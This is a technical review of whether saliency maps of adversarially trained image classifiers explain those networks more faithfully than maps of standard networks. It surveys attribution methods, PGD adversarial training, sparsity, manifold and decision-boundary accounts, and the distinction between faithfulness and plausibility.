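# Do attribution maps of adversarially robust image classifiers explain them more faithfully than maps of standard classifiers?

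## Attribution maps, adversarial training and the meaning of faithfulness

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks with millions of learned weights, and people cannot tell from the weights alone why a picture received its label. A common aid is an attribution map, which gives each pixel a number for how much it mattered to the classifier's output. People usually view it as a heat map over the picture, for instance to check whether a network recognises a dog by the animal itself or by the grass behind it. Some authors call attribution maps "saliency maps".

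Adversarial training makes a network resistant to deliberately perturbed images. As an unintended side effect, the network's attribution maps tend to trace the outline of the object, whereas an ordinary network's maps look like noise. It is hard to determine whether the cleaner maps also reflect the network's computation more accurately, because there is no independent record of what a deep network's output depends on.

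### Ways of computing a map

Let $x$ be the image, $x_i$ its $i$-th pixel value and $S_c(x)$ the network's score for class $c$. The simplest attribution map is the input gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel:

$$A_i = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

A large value means that a slight change to pixel $i$ would move the score a lot. Many papers display the absolute value. Others differentiate the training loss instead of the class score. For the usual cross-entropy loss $L$, the two gradients are related by $\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_x S_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the class-score gradients, and it shrinks towards zero as the predicted probability of the true class approaches 1.

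The gradient describes the network only in the immediate neighbourhood of one image, which can mislead. In Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient-based maps, the example is the one-pixel function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the pixel is the only thing that lifted the output from 0 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gives the method gradient × input, $A_i = x_i\,\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, which is still zero here. Integrated Gradients handles the case by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ (often all black) to the actual image:

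$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the total increase in the output. In general, the Integrated Gradients scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$.

SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to $n$ copies of the image and averages their attribution maps, $A = \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^n A(x + \eta_j)$ with $\eta_j \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$. The averaged map looks less grainy than a single gradient.

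Guided backpropagation changes the gradient computation at every rectified linear unit (a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), setting the backward signal to zero wherever that signal or the unit's input is negative. The maps are sharp, but *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) cites a proof that the method partly recovers the image itself, regardless of the classifier's decision. Grad-CAM weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then sums the weighted maps. The result is a coarse blob over the relevant region.

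Perturbation methods instead change parts of the image and measure how the output changes. RISE covers the image with many random masks, records the class score for each masked copy and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which it stayed visible. Extremal Perturbation searches for the smooth mask of a given area that keeps the class score as high as possible. Both need many passes through the network per map.

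### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

A network that classifies photographs almost perfectly can misclassify a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. The changed photograph is called an adversarial example. An attack algorithm computes the change from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is also the simplest attribution map. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), for instance, moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

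Adversarial training puts such images into the training set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure its standard form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $y$ the true label, $\delta$ the change to the image, and ε the perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attack may make. The inner part searches for the permitted change to each training image that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low on the changed images.

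Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD). The algorithm starts at a random point within the budget, computes the loss gradient, moves each pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the image back to the nearest permitted one if the step overshot:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

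After a few rounds of perturbation, the training procedure updates the weights on the resulting image. A single step, as in FGSM, is not enough: when Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large ε, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD.

Most studies measure the size of a change in one of two ways. An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets each pixel value change by at most ε. An ℓ2 budget of ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to ε, so an attack can alter a few pixels strongly or many pixels faintly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, an image has 3,072 values. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.314 on pixel values between 0 and 1. An attack within that budget could change a single value by 0.314 or all 3,072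 by about 0.006 each. Their ℓ∞ budget for the same images, 4/255, allows every value to change by about 0.016. Studies also differ in how they scale pixels. Kim and colleagues use a scale from −1 to 1, on which the same ε is half as large a change, so a value such as ε = 1 is hard to interpret without the norm and the pixel scale.

Robust classifiers are usually less accurate than standard ones on undisturbed images. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the robust version fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The gap persists in *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones. Accuracy on undisturbed images ranges from 82% to 94% for its robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and from 50% to 84% for its robust ImageNet models at 4/255. On ImageNet,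 robust models are still substantially less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss of clean accuracy with a constructed problem. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Each of $d$ weak features is almost pure noise, with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is tiny. Let $d$ be 10,000 and $\eta$ be 0.03. The average of the weak features then has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time, and a classifier trained for the highest accuracy will use it. But an attack that shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label changes the mean to $-0.03y$, and the same classifier is now wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.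 Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this problem, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 99% has robust accuracy of at most 19%.

A robust network and a standard network of the same architecture may therefore depend on different features of the same image. If so, their maps should differ, regardless of visual quality.

### The first reports of cleaner gradients

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, suspected that noisy maps come from a fault in the network. They argued that methods such as SmoothGrad may hide background pixels to which the network really is sensitive. They therefore changed the network itself by adding a penalty, $\lambda\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$, to the training loss to keep the input gradient small. They trained small convolutional networks on three sets of digit and letter images.

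The penalised networks resisted attacks that had worked against other models. Their gradients also looked smoother and easier to relate to the character in the image, though Ross and Doshi-Velez said they could make no quantitative claim about this. Their pilot experiment with 11 people used adversarial examples, not maps. The subjects identified 16.4% of the penalised network's adversarial handwritten digits as the digit the attack was aiming for, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network.

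Adversarial training did less well in that paper, producing gradients that seemed only "slightly more interpretable" than those of ordinary networks. The adversarially trained networks learned from a mix of clean images and one-step FGSM examples at ε = 0.3. Given what Mądry and colleagues found about one-step training, these networks may not have been very robust, which would explain the weak effect, though neither paper tests this.

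Tsipras and colleagues trained robust networks with PGD on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet with nine broad animal classes. The loss gradients of these networks followed edges and other features that a person would notice, while those of standard networks had no coherent pattern. The only processing was to clip extreme values and rescale the gradients for display. They also changed images by following the gradient much further than the training budget allowed, up to an ℓ2 distance of 40 on the ImageNet images, compared with 1 in training. The images gradually acquired features of another class when the network was robust, but became noisy versions of themselves when it was standard.

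Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same resemblance to the target class in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. This suggests that the effect comes with robustness in general and is not specific to PGD. However, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that the gradients' resemblance to natural image structure peaks at an intermediate level of robustness and is missing in both weakly and excessively robust models.

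These observations all concern appearance, and Tsipras and colleagues called theirs exploratory. But they interpreted the gradients as showing which features most affect the prediction, and took the maps' clean look as evidence that robust networks learn representations closer to human perception. That conclusion depends on the maps being accurate as well as clean.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

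The terms for this distinction come from research on language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation that sounds right but does not describe how the model made the prediction, and would be better off with no explanation.

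They draw rules for testing from this. People should not rate explanations for faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. Tests also should not compare explanations with human labels of what is important, because the model may have used something else, and may have been wrong. The second rule matters a good deal for image maps. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) classifies measures that count how many high-scoring pixels fall inside a hand-drawn region around the object as plausibility measures. If a classifier identifies boats by the water, a faithful map gives the water high scores, so it does poorly on such a measure.

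Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies, so one can always find an input on which it fails. They want faithfulness measured by degree, possibly on different scales for different models and tasks. A graded measure suits a comparison between robust and standard networks, where no one expects either map to be perfect and the question is which is more faithful.

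None of this says how to measure the degree. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer a definition that one can check, in terms of interventions, meaning deliberate changes to the input or to the model's internal state. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

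- Agreement: the attribution scores predict the observed effects of the interventions to within ξ.
- Validity: the interventions produce inputs or states of a kind that the model's training covered.

They wrote it for language models, where the typical intervention replaces a word with a mask marker, but it also applies to pixels. Gradients can fail on agreement because they describe the effect of infinitesimal changes, while users want to know what happens when part of the input disappears. Tests that blank out pixels can fail on validity because a photograph with grey patches may be unlike anything in the training set, and the output then reflects how the network handles the patches more than the effect of losing those pixels.

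The gradient of a linear classifier can be faithful without looking plausible. If the score is $S(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, the gradient is the list of weights, the same for every image. With four pixels and $w = (0.3, -0.2, 0.1, -0.4)$, raising the first pixel by 0.5 and the fourth by 0.25 changes the score by $0.15 - 0.10 = 0.05$. The gradient predicts this change exactly, as it does any other change, however large. If the image has 784 pixels and the weights are a mix of positive and negative values with no relation between neighbours, the gradient looks like television static. Most viewers would dismiss it, yet it meets the agreement condition with ξ = 0.

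Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels only weakly related to the label, and with finite data some of those weights can come from chance patterns in the training sample. Adversarial training produced a classifier that left the weak pixels out, so its gradient map has fewer stray marks. The two maps are equally faithful, because each gradient exactly matches its own classifier's weights.

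Because deep networks are not linear, the noise in their gradient maps has two possible sources. The network may depend on scattered pixels, in which case the noisy map is right. Or the gradient at one image may poorly predict how the network responds to changes large enough to matter, in which case the map is wrong and a cleaner one might be better. We cannot tell which is true by looking at the map.

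### One method, two models

Kim and colleagues write $\mu(f, g)$ for the score that a test of accuracy gives an attribution method $g$ applied to a network $f$. The score depends on both, but earlier work held $f$ fixed and looked for a better $g$, which led to Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. One can also hold $g$ fixed, say at the plain gradient, and vary $f$ by training it differently. The claim that robust networks have better maps then compares $\mu(f_{\text{robust}}, g)$ with $\mu(f_{\text{standard}}, g)$. Kim and colleagues' strict version of the claim requires the lowest score among robust networks to exceed the highest among standard ones. They report weaker evidence, namely mostly positive correlations between the perturbation budget used in training and the score in tests that remove pixels and retrain the network.

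Researchers designed most such tests to rank attribution methods on a single network, where any difference in score has to come from the maps. In a comparison of two networks, a difference in score can also come from the networks themselves.

A common test of attribution maps sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero and measures how far the score falls, on the reasoning that a good map finds the pixels that matter. This test can mislead when it compares maps of different classifiers. Suppose two linear classifiers score an image of 100 pixels, all with value 1. Classifier A gives every pixel a weight of 0.01, while classifier B gives ten pixels a weight of 0.1 and the rest 0. Both scores are 1, and the gradient map gives each classifier's weights exactly. Setting the ten highest-ranked pixels to zero lowers B's score to 0 but A's only to 0.9. The scores fall by different amounts because B concentrates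 its evidence in ten pixels and A spreads it over all 100, though both maps are exact.

The test works well on B alone. Removing the ten pixels that the gradient ranks highest reduces the score to zero, while removing ten at random lowers it by 0.1 on average, so the test correctly rates the gradient above a random ranking. Kim and colleagues subtract the result of a random ranking from each network's score, a sensible precaution in case networks differ in how well they tolerate damage of any kind. But the correction does not help here, since the corrected scores are 0.9 for B and 0 for A.

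Robust and standard networks may well differ in how many features they rely on, since in a problem constructed by Tsipras and colleagues the robust classifier relies on one feature and the standard one on thousands. They also differ in accuracy and often in confidence, which affects tests that measure how far a probability falls, because the size of the fall depends on the starting probability.

Robust and standard networks also differ on the validity condition. Adversarial training covers every change within the budget, so small disturbances are a legitimate intervention on a robust network in the sense of Madsen and colleagues. A standard network has had no training on worst-case disturbances of any size. Blanking out a white pixel by turning it mid-grey changes it by about 127/255, some sixteen times an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Neither network's training covers such a change, and the two may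 err in different directions.

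## Why adversarial training makes gradient maps cleaner

The adversarial training objective contains no term for how a gradient looks, but researchers have proposed several ways the training could change its appearance. Training may push most entries of the gradient towards zero, turn the gradient towards directions in which natural images vary, or smooth the classifier's decision boundary. These mechanisms have different consequences for faithfulness.

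### Sparse gradients

Take a linear classifier with score $w\cdot x$ and a label $y$ of +1 or −1. The classifier is right when the margin $y\,w\cdot x$ is positive. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε does the most damage by moving every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, $\delta_i = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Pixel $i$ then takes $\varepsilon|w_i|$ off the margin, and the whole attack costs

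$$y\,w\cdot x - y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the vulnerability of neural networks mainly on linear behaviour of this kind.

The weight vectors $w = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ both have Euclidean length 1. At ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ attack reduces the first classifier's margin by 0.10 and the second's by $0.1 \times 1.4 = 0.14$. Adversarial training therefore favours the first, which ignores the second pixel. The difference grows with the number of pixels. A weight vector of length 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image loses 55 times as much margin as one that uses a single value. An ℓ2 attack with the same budget reduces the margin of both two-pixel classifiers by 0.10, because the best ℓ2 attack moves the image along $w$ and reduces the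 margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$.

A small change $\delta$ moves the score $S$ of a nonlinear classifier by about $\nabla_x S\cdot\delta$, so a small attack of size $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x S\|_*$. Here $\|v\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} v\cdot\delta$ is the dual norm, which is the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks and the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks. Training against small ℓ∞ attacks thus resembles ordinary training with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. This penalty pushes small and large entries toward zero with equal force, so it tends to make weak entries exactly zero.

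Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out what this does to single weights in a one-layer network. They define the strength of feature $i$ as $a_i = \mathbb E[y\,x_i]$, its average agreement with the label. If the feature is independent of the others given the label, an average training step moves a non-zero weight away from zero by at most

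$$\bar g'\,\big(a_i\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i) - \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\bar g' \ge 0$ is the average slope of the loss. A negative value means that the weight shrinks. In the constructed problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features have strength 0.03 and the attack shifts them by 0.06, so each weak weight shrinks by at least $0.03\,\bar g'$ per step until it is near zero. Ordinary training has no ε term and lets the same weights grow. Chalasani and colleagues also show that in one-layer networks the Integrated Gradients scores are proportional to weight times change in input, so sparse weights give sparse maps.

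They then measured sparsity in trained models with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the total score. They compared adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, a more familiar way to make weights sparse. The figures show the change for Integrated Gradients maps relative to an ordinary model.

| Dataset and model | Gini gain, adversarial training | Gini gain, ℓ1 weight penalty | Accuracy lost, adversarial training | Accuracy lost, ℓ1 weight penalty |
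|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% | 1.51% |
| Mushroom, logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Spambase, logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

On the two tabular datasets, where the models are linear, the methods do about equally well, as the theory predicts. On images, the weight penalty has little effect. So sparse weights alone do not explain the sparse maps of deep networks, and neither does the one-layer analysis.

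Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found the same trend in plain gradient maps. Adversarial training raised the Gini index from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the index rose only from 0.51 to 0.53. They trained the ImageNette model with a perturbation budget of 1/255, and it kept only 12.2% accuracy under attack, so it may not have been robust enough to show a large effect.

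Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, carried the dual-norm argument beyond linear models. They study networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units that sort inputs into two classes, 0 and 1. Their training objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(X_i),Y_i\big) \;+\; \varepsilon_n\,\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_{\varepsilon_n}(f)\;+\;\lambda_n R.$$

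The first term is the ordinary loss over $n$ training points. The second is the most that an attack within the budget $\varepsilon_n$ can raise $f$ at a class-0 point or lower it at a class-1 point, averaged over the training points and divided by $\varepsilon_n$. The third, $R$, is weight decay, half the sum of the squared weights. This objective is exactly adversarial training for certain losses and closely related to it for others, including the usual cross-entropy loss.

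Lunk and colleagues let the training set and the hidden layer grow without limit while the budget and the weight decay shrink to zero. The budget must shrink slowly enough, for instance as $n^{-1/3}$ with as many hidden units as training points, and $\lambda_n/\varepsilon_n$ must approach a fixed positive number α. They prove that the trained networks then have a subsequence that converges to a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, the limit is one that minimises

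$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

Here μ is the distribution of inputs. The second term, the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a network of any width can represent $f$. With ℓ∞ attacks, the first term is the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. For a linear classifier, the expression reduces to $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$.

In the limit, the adversarial term is a tie-breaker between equally accurate classifiers. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in the plane whose two possible labels are equally likely inside a central square, so every decision boundary through the square is equally good. Ordinary training produced a boundary that wound around individual training points. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced a short boundary with segments parallel to the axes, where the gradient involves only one of the two coordinates.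 Training against ℓ2 attacks also produced a short boundary, but it ran diagonally, so the gradient involved both.

The theorem does not cover the networks used in practice, which have many layers and classes and are trained with a fixed budget. For those, Lunk and colleagues ran experiments, training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of ℓ∞ budgets and examining published ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. Larger budgets gave input gradients with a smaller ℓ1 norm and more entries below any given threshold. Shrinking all gradients would also put more entries below a threshold, so they computed Hoyer's sparsity measure, which does not change when a map is multiplied by a constant. This measure also rose with larger budgets. For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, it was about 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after adversarial training, on a scale from 0 to 1.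 Weight decay alone hardly changed it. Few entries are exactly zero, so "sparse" here means that most values are very small.

A linear classifier's gradient is faithful whether it is sparse or dense. Lunk and colleagues point out that, for nonlinear classifiers, their penalty favours functions whose gradient is zero at many data points and sparse at the rest, which lie near the decision boundary. The gradient map of such a classifier is blank for many images, although removing the object from the picture could still change the output. Similarly, the one-pixel function $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ has zero gradient at $x = 2$, although setting $x$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. By flattening the function around the training images, adversarial training could make the map cleaner but a poorer guide to the effects of large changes to the image.

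Sparsity also doesn't explain some clean maps. When Lunk and colleagues trained against ℓ2 attacks, Hoyer's measure of sparsity stayed about the same or fell, but ℓ2-trained networks also have gradients that follow the object. Kim and colleagues describe the gradients of ℓ∞-trained networks as very sparse but discontinuous, and those of ℓ2-trained networks as smooth and less sparse.

### Closeness to natural images

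Almost every possible array of pixel values looks like static. Researchers often describe natural images as a thin curved surface, the image manifold, inside the larger space of all arrays. Moving an image along this surface turns it into another plausible image, while moving it off the surface adds patterns that no photograph contains. If a robust network's gradient points along the surface, its gradient map should look like part of a picture.

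Kim and colleagues tested this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained a VAE-GAN, a generative model whose encoder compresses an image to a short list of numbers (10 for the two greyscale datasets, 128 for CIFAR-10) and whose decoder rebuilds the image from that list. A list this short cannot hold arbitrary noise, so the rebuilt image $\pi(x)$ should lie near the manifold, and the distance $\|x - \pi(x)\|_2$ estimates how far $x$ is from the manifold.

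They attacked standard and robust networks with the same ℓ2 budget of 12, kept the attacks that changed the prediction, and measured the distance between each attacked image and its rebuilt version. They chose ℓ2 attacks because these preserve the direction of the gradient, which ℓ∞ attacks distort by clipping. On all three datasets the distance was smaller for robust networks than for standard ones, and smaller still for networks trained against stronger attacks.

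The experiment provides limited evidence about gradient maps. Its ℓ2 budget of 12 is far larger than the budgets used in training, which were at most 1.6 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly, a budget of 12 would change every CIFAR-10 value by about a ninth of its range. The attack also takes 40 steps, so the result combines gradients at many points, not only the gradient at the original image. The distance also depends on how accurately the VAE-GAN reconstructs images.

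Kim and colleagues conjecture a cause based on an earlier idea called boundary tilting. Suppose one class lies near the point $(1, 0.1)$ and the other near $(-1, -0.1)$, so the classes differ a lot in the first coordinate and a little in the second. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate separates them perfectly, but its decision boundary is only 0.1 away from each class. A push of slightly more than 0.1 along that coordinate changes its output, and the pushed point, such as $(1, -0.01)$, resembles neither class. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has its boundary at a distance of 1. Training against attacks of size 0.25 therefore rules out the classifier that uses the second coordinate and keeps the one that uses the first.

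In their own check, Kim and colleagues trained small networks on two elongated clouds of points. The standard network's boundary was tilted along the direction in which the data varied least. Adversarial training reduced the tilt, and training against a stronger attack reduced it further. They left a more thorough test on images to later work.

In the two-point example both gradients are exact. The first classifier's gradient, $(0, 1)$, points along the coordinate the classifier uses, even though that coordinate barely matters in the data. If standard image networks have tilted boundaries, their noisy maps correctly show a dependence on patterns that people cannot see. Kim and colleagues draw no conclusion about accuracy from the manifold result and instead test it by retraining.

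*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* turns the geometric picture into a statement that one can prove. At an image $x$, split the gradient into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ along the manifold and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it. Add faint random noise $u$ to the image, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of the noise that leaves the manifold. As the noise becomes very faint,

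$$\frac{\mathbb E\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb E\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2+\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}.$$

The left side is the share of the network's response to noise that comes from the off-manifold part of the noise. The right side is the share of the gradient that points off the manifold. With $g_{\text{on}} = 3$ and $g_{\text{off}} = 1$, both equal one tenth. A network has gradients along the manifold exactly when it is relatively insensitive to changes off the manifold, a property the 2023 paper calls off-manifold robustness.

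The derivation uses only the definition of a derivative, so it also holds for standard networks. If a standard network's gradient is very noisy, the network does respond to faint noise, and its noisy map accurately shows how it reacts to very small changes.

Robust training favours off-manifold robustness even though its attacks may go in any direction. The paper explains this using the gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez, which splits into $\lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. The classification loss opposes shrinking the first part, because the network must respond to the differences between real images of different classes, but it doesn't oppose shrinking the second. If images divide into a signal that carries the label and a distractor, such as a background, that is statistically independent of it, the gradient of an ideal classifier with full knowledge of the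 data points only to the signal, because the distractor's contribution cancels out. With many varied classes such a division may not exist, since the background can itself carry information about the label.

To test this, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training at many strengths. They estimated the manifold around each image with an autoencoder, added noise along and off it, and measured how much the output changed. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. Stronger robust training steadily lowered sensitivity off the manifold and left sensitivity along it roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The researchers call this excessive robustness. The network no longer responds to differences that distinguish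 real images, and its gradients no longer look natural.

The paper measures the look of a classifier's gradient map by comparing the gradient with that of a diffusion model, a generative model that stands in for the unknown ideal classifier. The comparison uses a score built to match human judgements of similarity, so it measures plausibility. It does not show that the unattractive map of an excessively robust network reflects that network less accurately. The researchers also say they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness in general.

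Another of their experiments uses only the networks' outputs, not the appearance of the maps. They placed a letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit, so that the letter carried no information about the label, and added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained network's relative sensitivity to the letter was much lower still. This is direct evidence that the two networks depend on the image in different ways.

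*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the gradients of adversarially trained face classifiers trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that the set of all inputs a network recognises as a given concept has fewer dimensions in more robust networks, which leaves less room for images that look like static to a person.

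### Smoother decision boundaries

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta argue in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) that an explanation of a classification should describe the nearby decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. "Normal" in the title refers to the normal vector, the direction perpendicular to that surface. A linear classifier has one flat boundary, and the classifier's gradient is normal to it at every input.

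A network of rectified linear units divides the input space into many small regions. Within each region, the same units are active and the network is a linear function. The gradient at an image describes only the linear function in that image's region. If the nearest decision boundary lies in another region, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary that this linear function would have if it continued beyond its region, which may not be part of any actual decision boundary.

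Wang and colleagues bound the resulting error. Let $x'$ be the closest point to $x$ on a decision boundary and $n$ the boundary's normal vector there. If the gradient changes by at most λ times the distance moved in a neighbourhood that includes $x'$, then

$$\|n - \nabla_x S(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The gradient is closer to the normal vector when the function is smoother (λ is smaller). But adversarial training also moves the boundary away from the training images, which increases the distance $\|x - x'\|$. The bound tightens only if λ falls by a larger factor than the distance grows.

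They then compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at its closest adversarial example, which is normal to the decision boundary. Finding the closest example exactly is computationally infeasible for such networks, so they ran several attacks and kept the nearest result. For ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, the average ℓ2 distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for the standard network, 0.41 after training with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, and 1.61 after training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

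These figures overstate the improvement if the gradients of robust networks are shorter, as Lunk and colleagues found with the ℓ1 norm. For example, the vectors $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$ are about 14 apart, while $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ are about 0.7 apart, but both pairs are at right angles. Comparing directions instead of distances would separate better alignment from smaller gradients.

The same analysis suggests a way to improve the maps of networks that are not robust. Wang and colleagues define the boundary-based saliency map as the gradient at the closest adversarial example. Their Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) is Integrated Gradients with that example as the baseline instead of a black image. BIG adds up gradients along the short line from the decision boundary to the image, so it reflects several nearby pieces of the boundary.

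They scored the maps on 1,500 ImageNet photographs for which people had drawn a box around the object. One score is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the box:

| Map | Standard network | Robust network (ℓ2, ε = 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the closest adversarial example | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients, usual baseline | 0.50 | 0.65 |
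| BIG | 0.54 | 0.74 |

By this score, BIG improves on ordinary Integrated Gradients for the standard network without changing its weights, so part of the visual gain is available without robust training, though SmoothGrad gains as much. BIG also reaches 0.87 on the standard network for the share of pixels inside the box with positive attribution, while the other methods stay between 0.50 and 0.58. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of this advantage may come from the choice of baseline.

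Replacing the standard network's gradient with the boundary's normal vector leaves the score at 0.47 (second row of the table). This fits poorly with the proposed mechanism, because if standard networks had noisy maps because their gradients miss that vector, the replacement should clean up the map. Wang and colleagues conclude that a good explanation must combine several pieces of the boundary. Within the standard network, images whose gradient lies closer to the boundary gradient do have more of their attribution inside the box, but the correlation is moderate (0.46), and two other box scores show almost no correlation or a slightly negative one. All of these scores measure plausibility, meaning agreement with boxes that people drew, and Wang and colleagues add that many boxes miss relevant objects or include too much.

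Smoothness is more directly connected to faithfulness than sparsity or closeness to images is. For example, the one-pixel network $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ is a straight line with a fine ripple. Its gradient at $x = 0$ is 11, which predicts that raising the pixel by 0.5 will raise the output by 5.5. The actual rise is 0.47. If training removes the ripple, the gradient becomes 1 and correctly predicts a rise of 0.5. The robust network's map is therefore more accurate for changes of a useful size, although both gradients are exact for very small changes.

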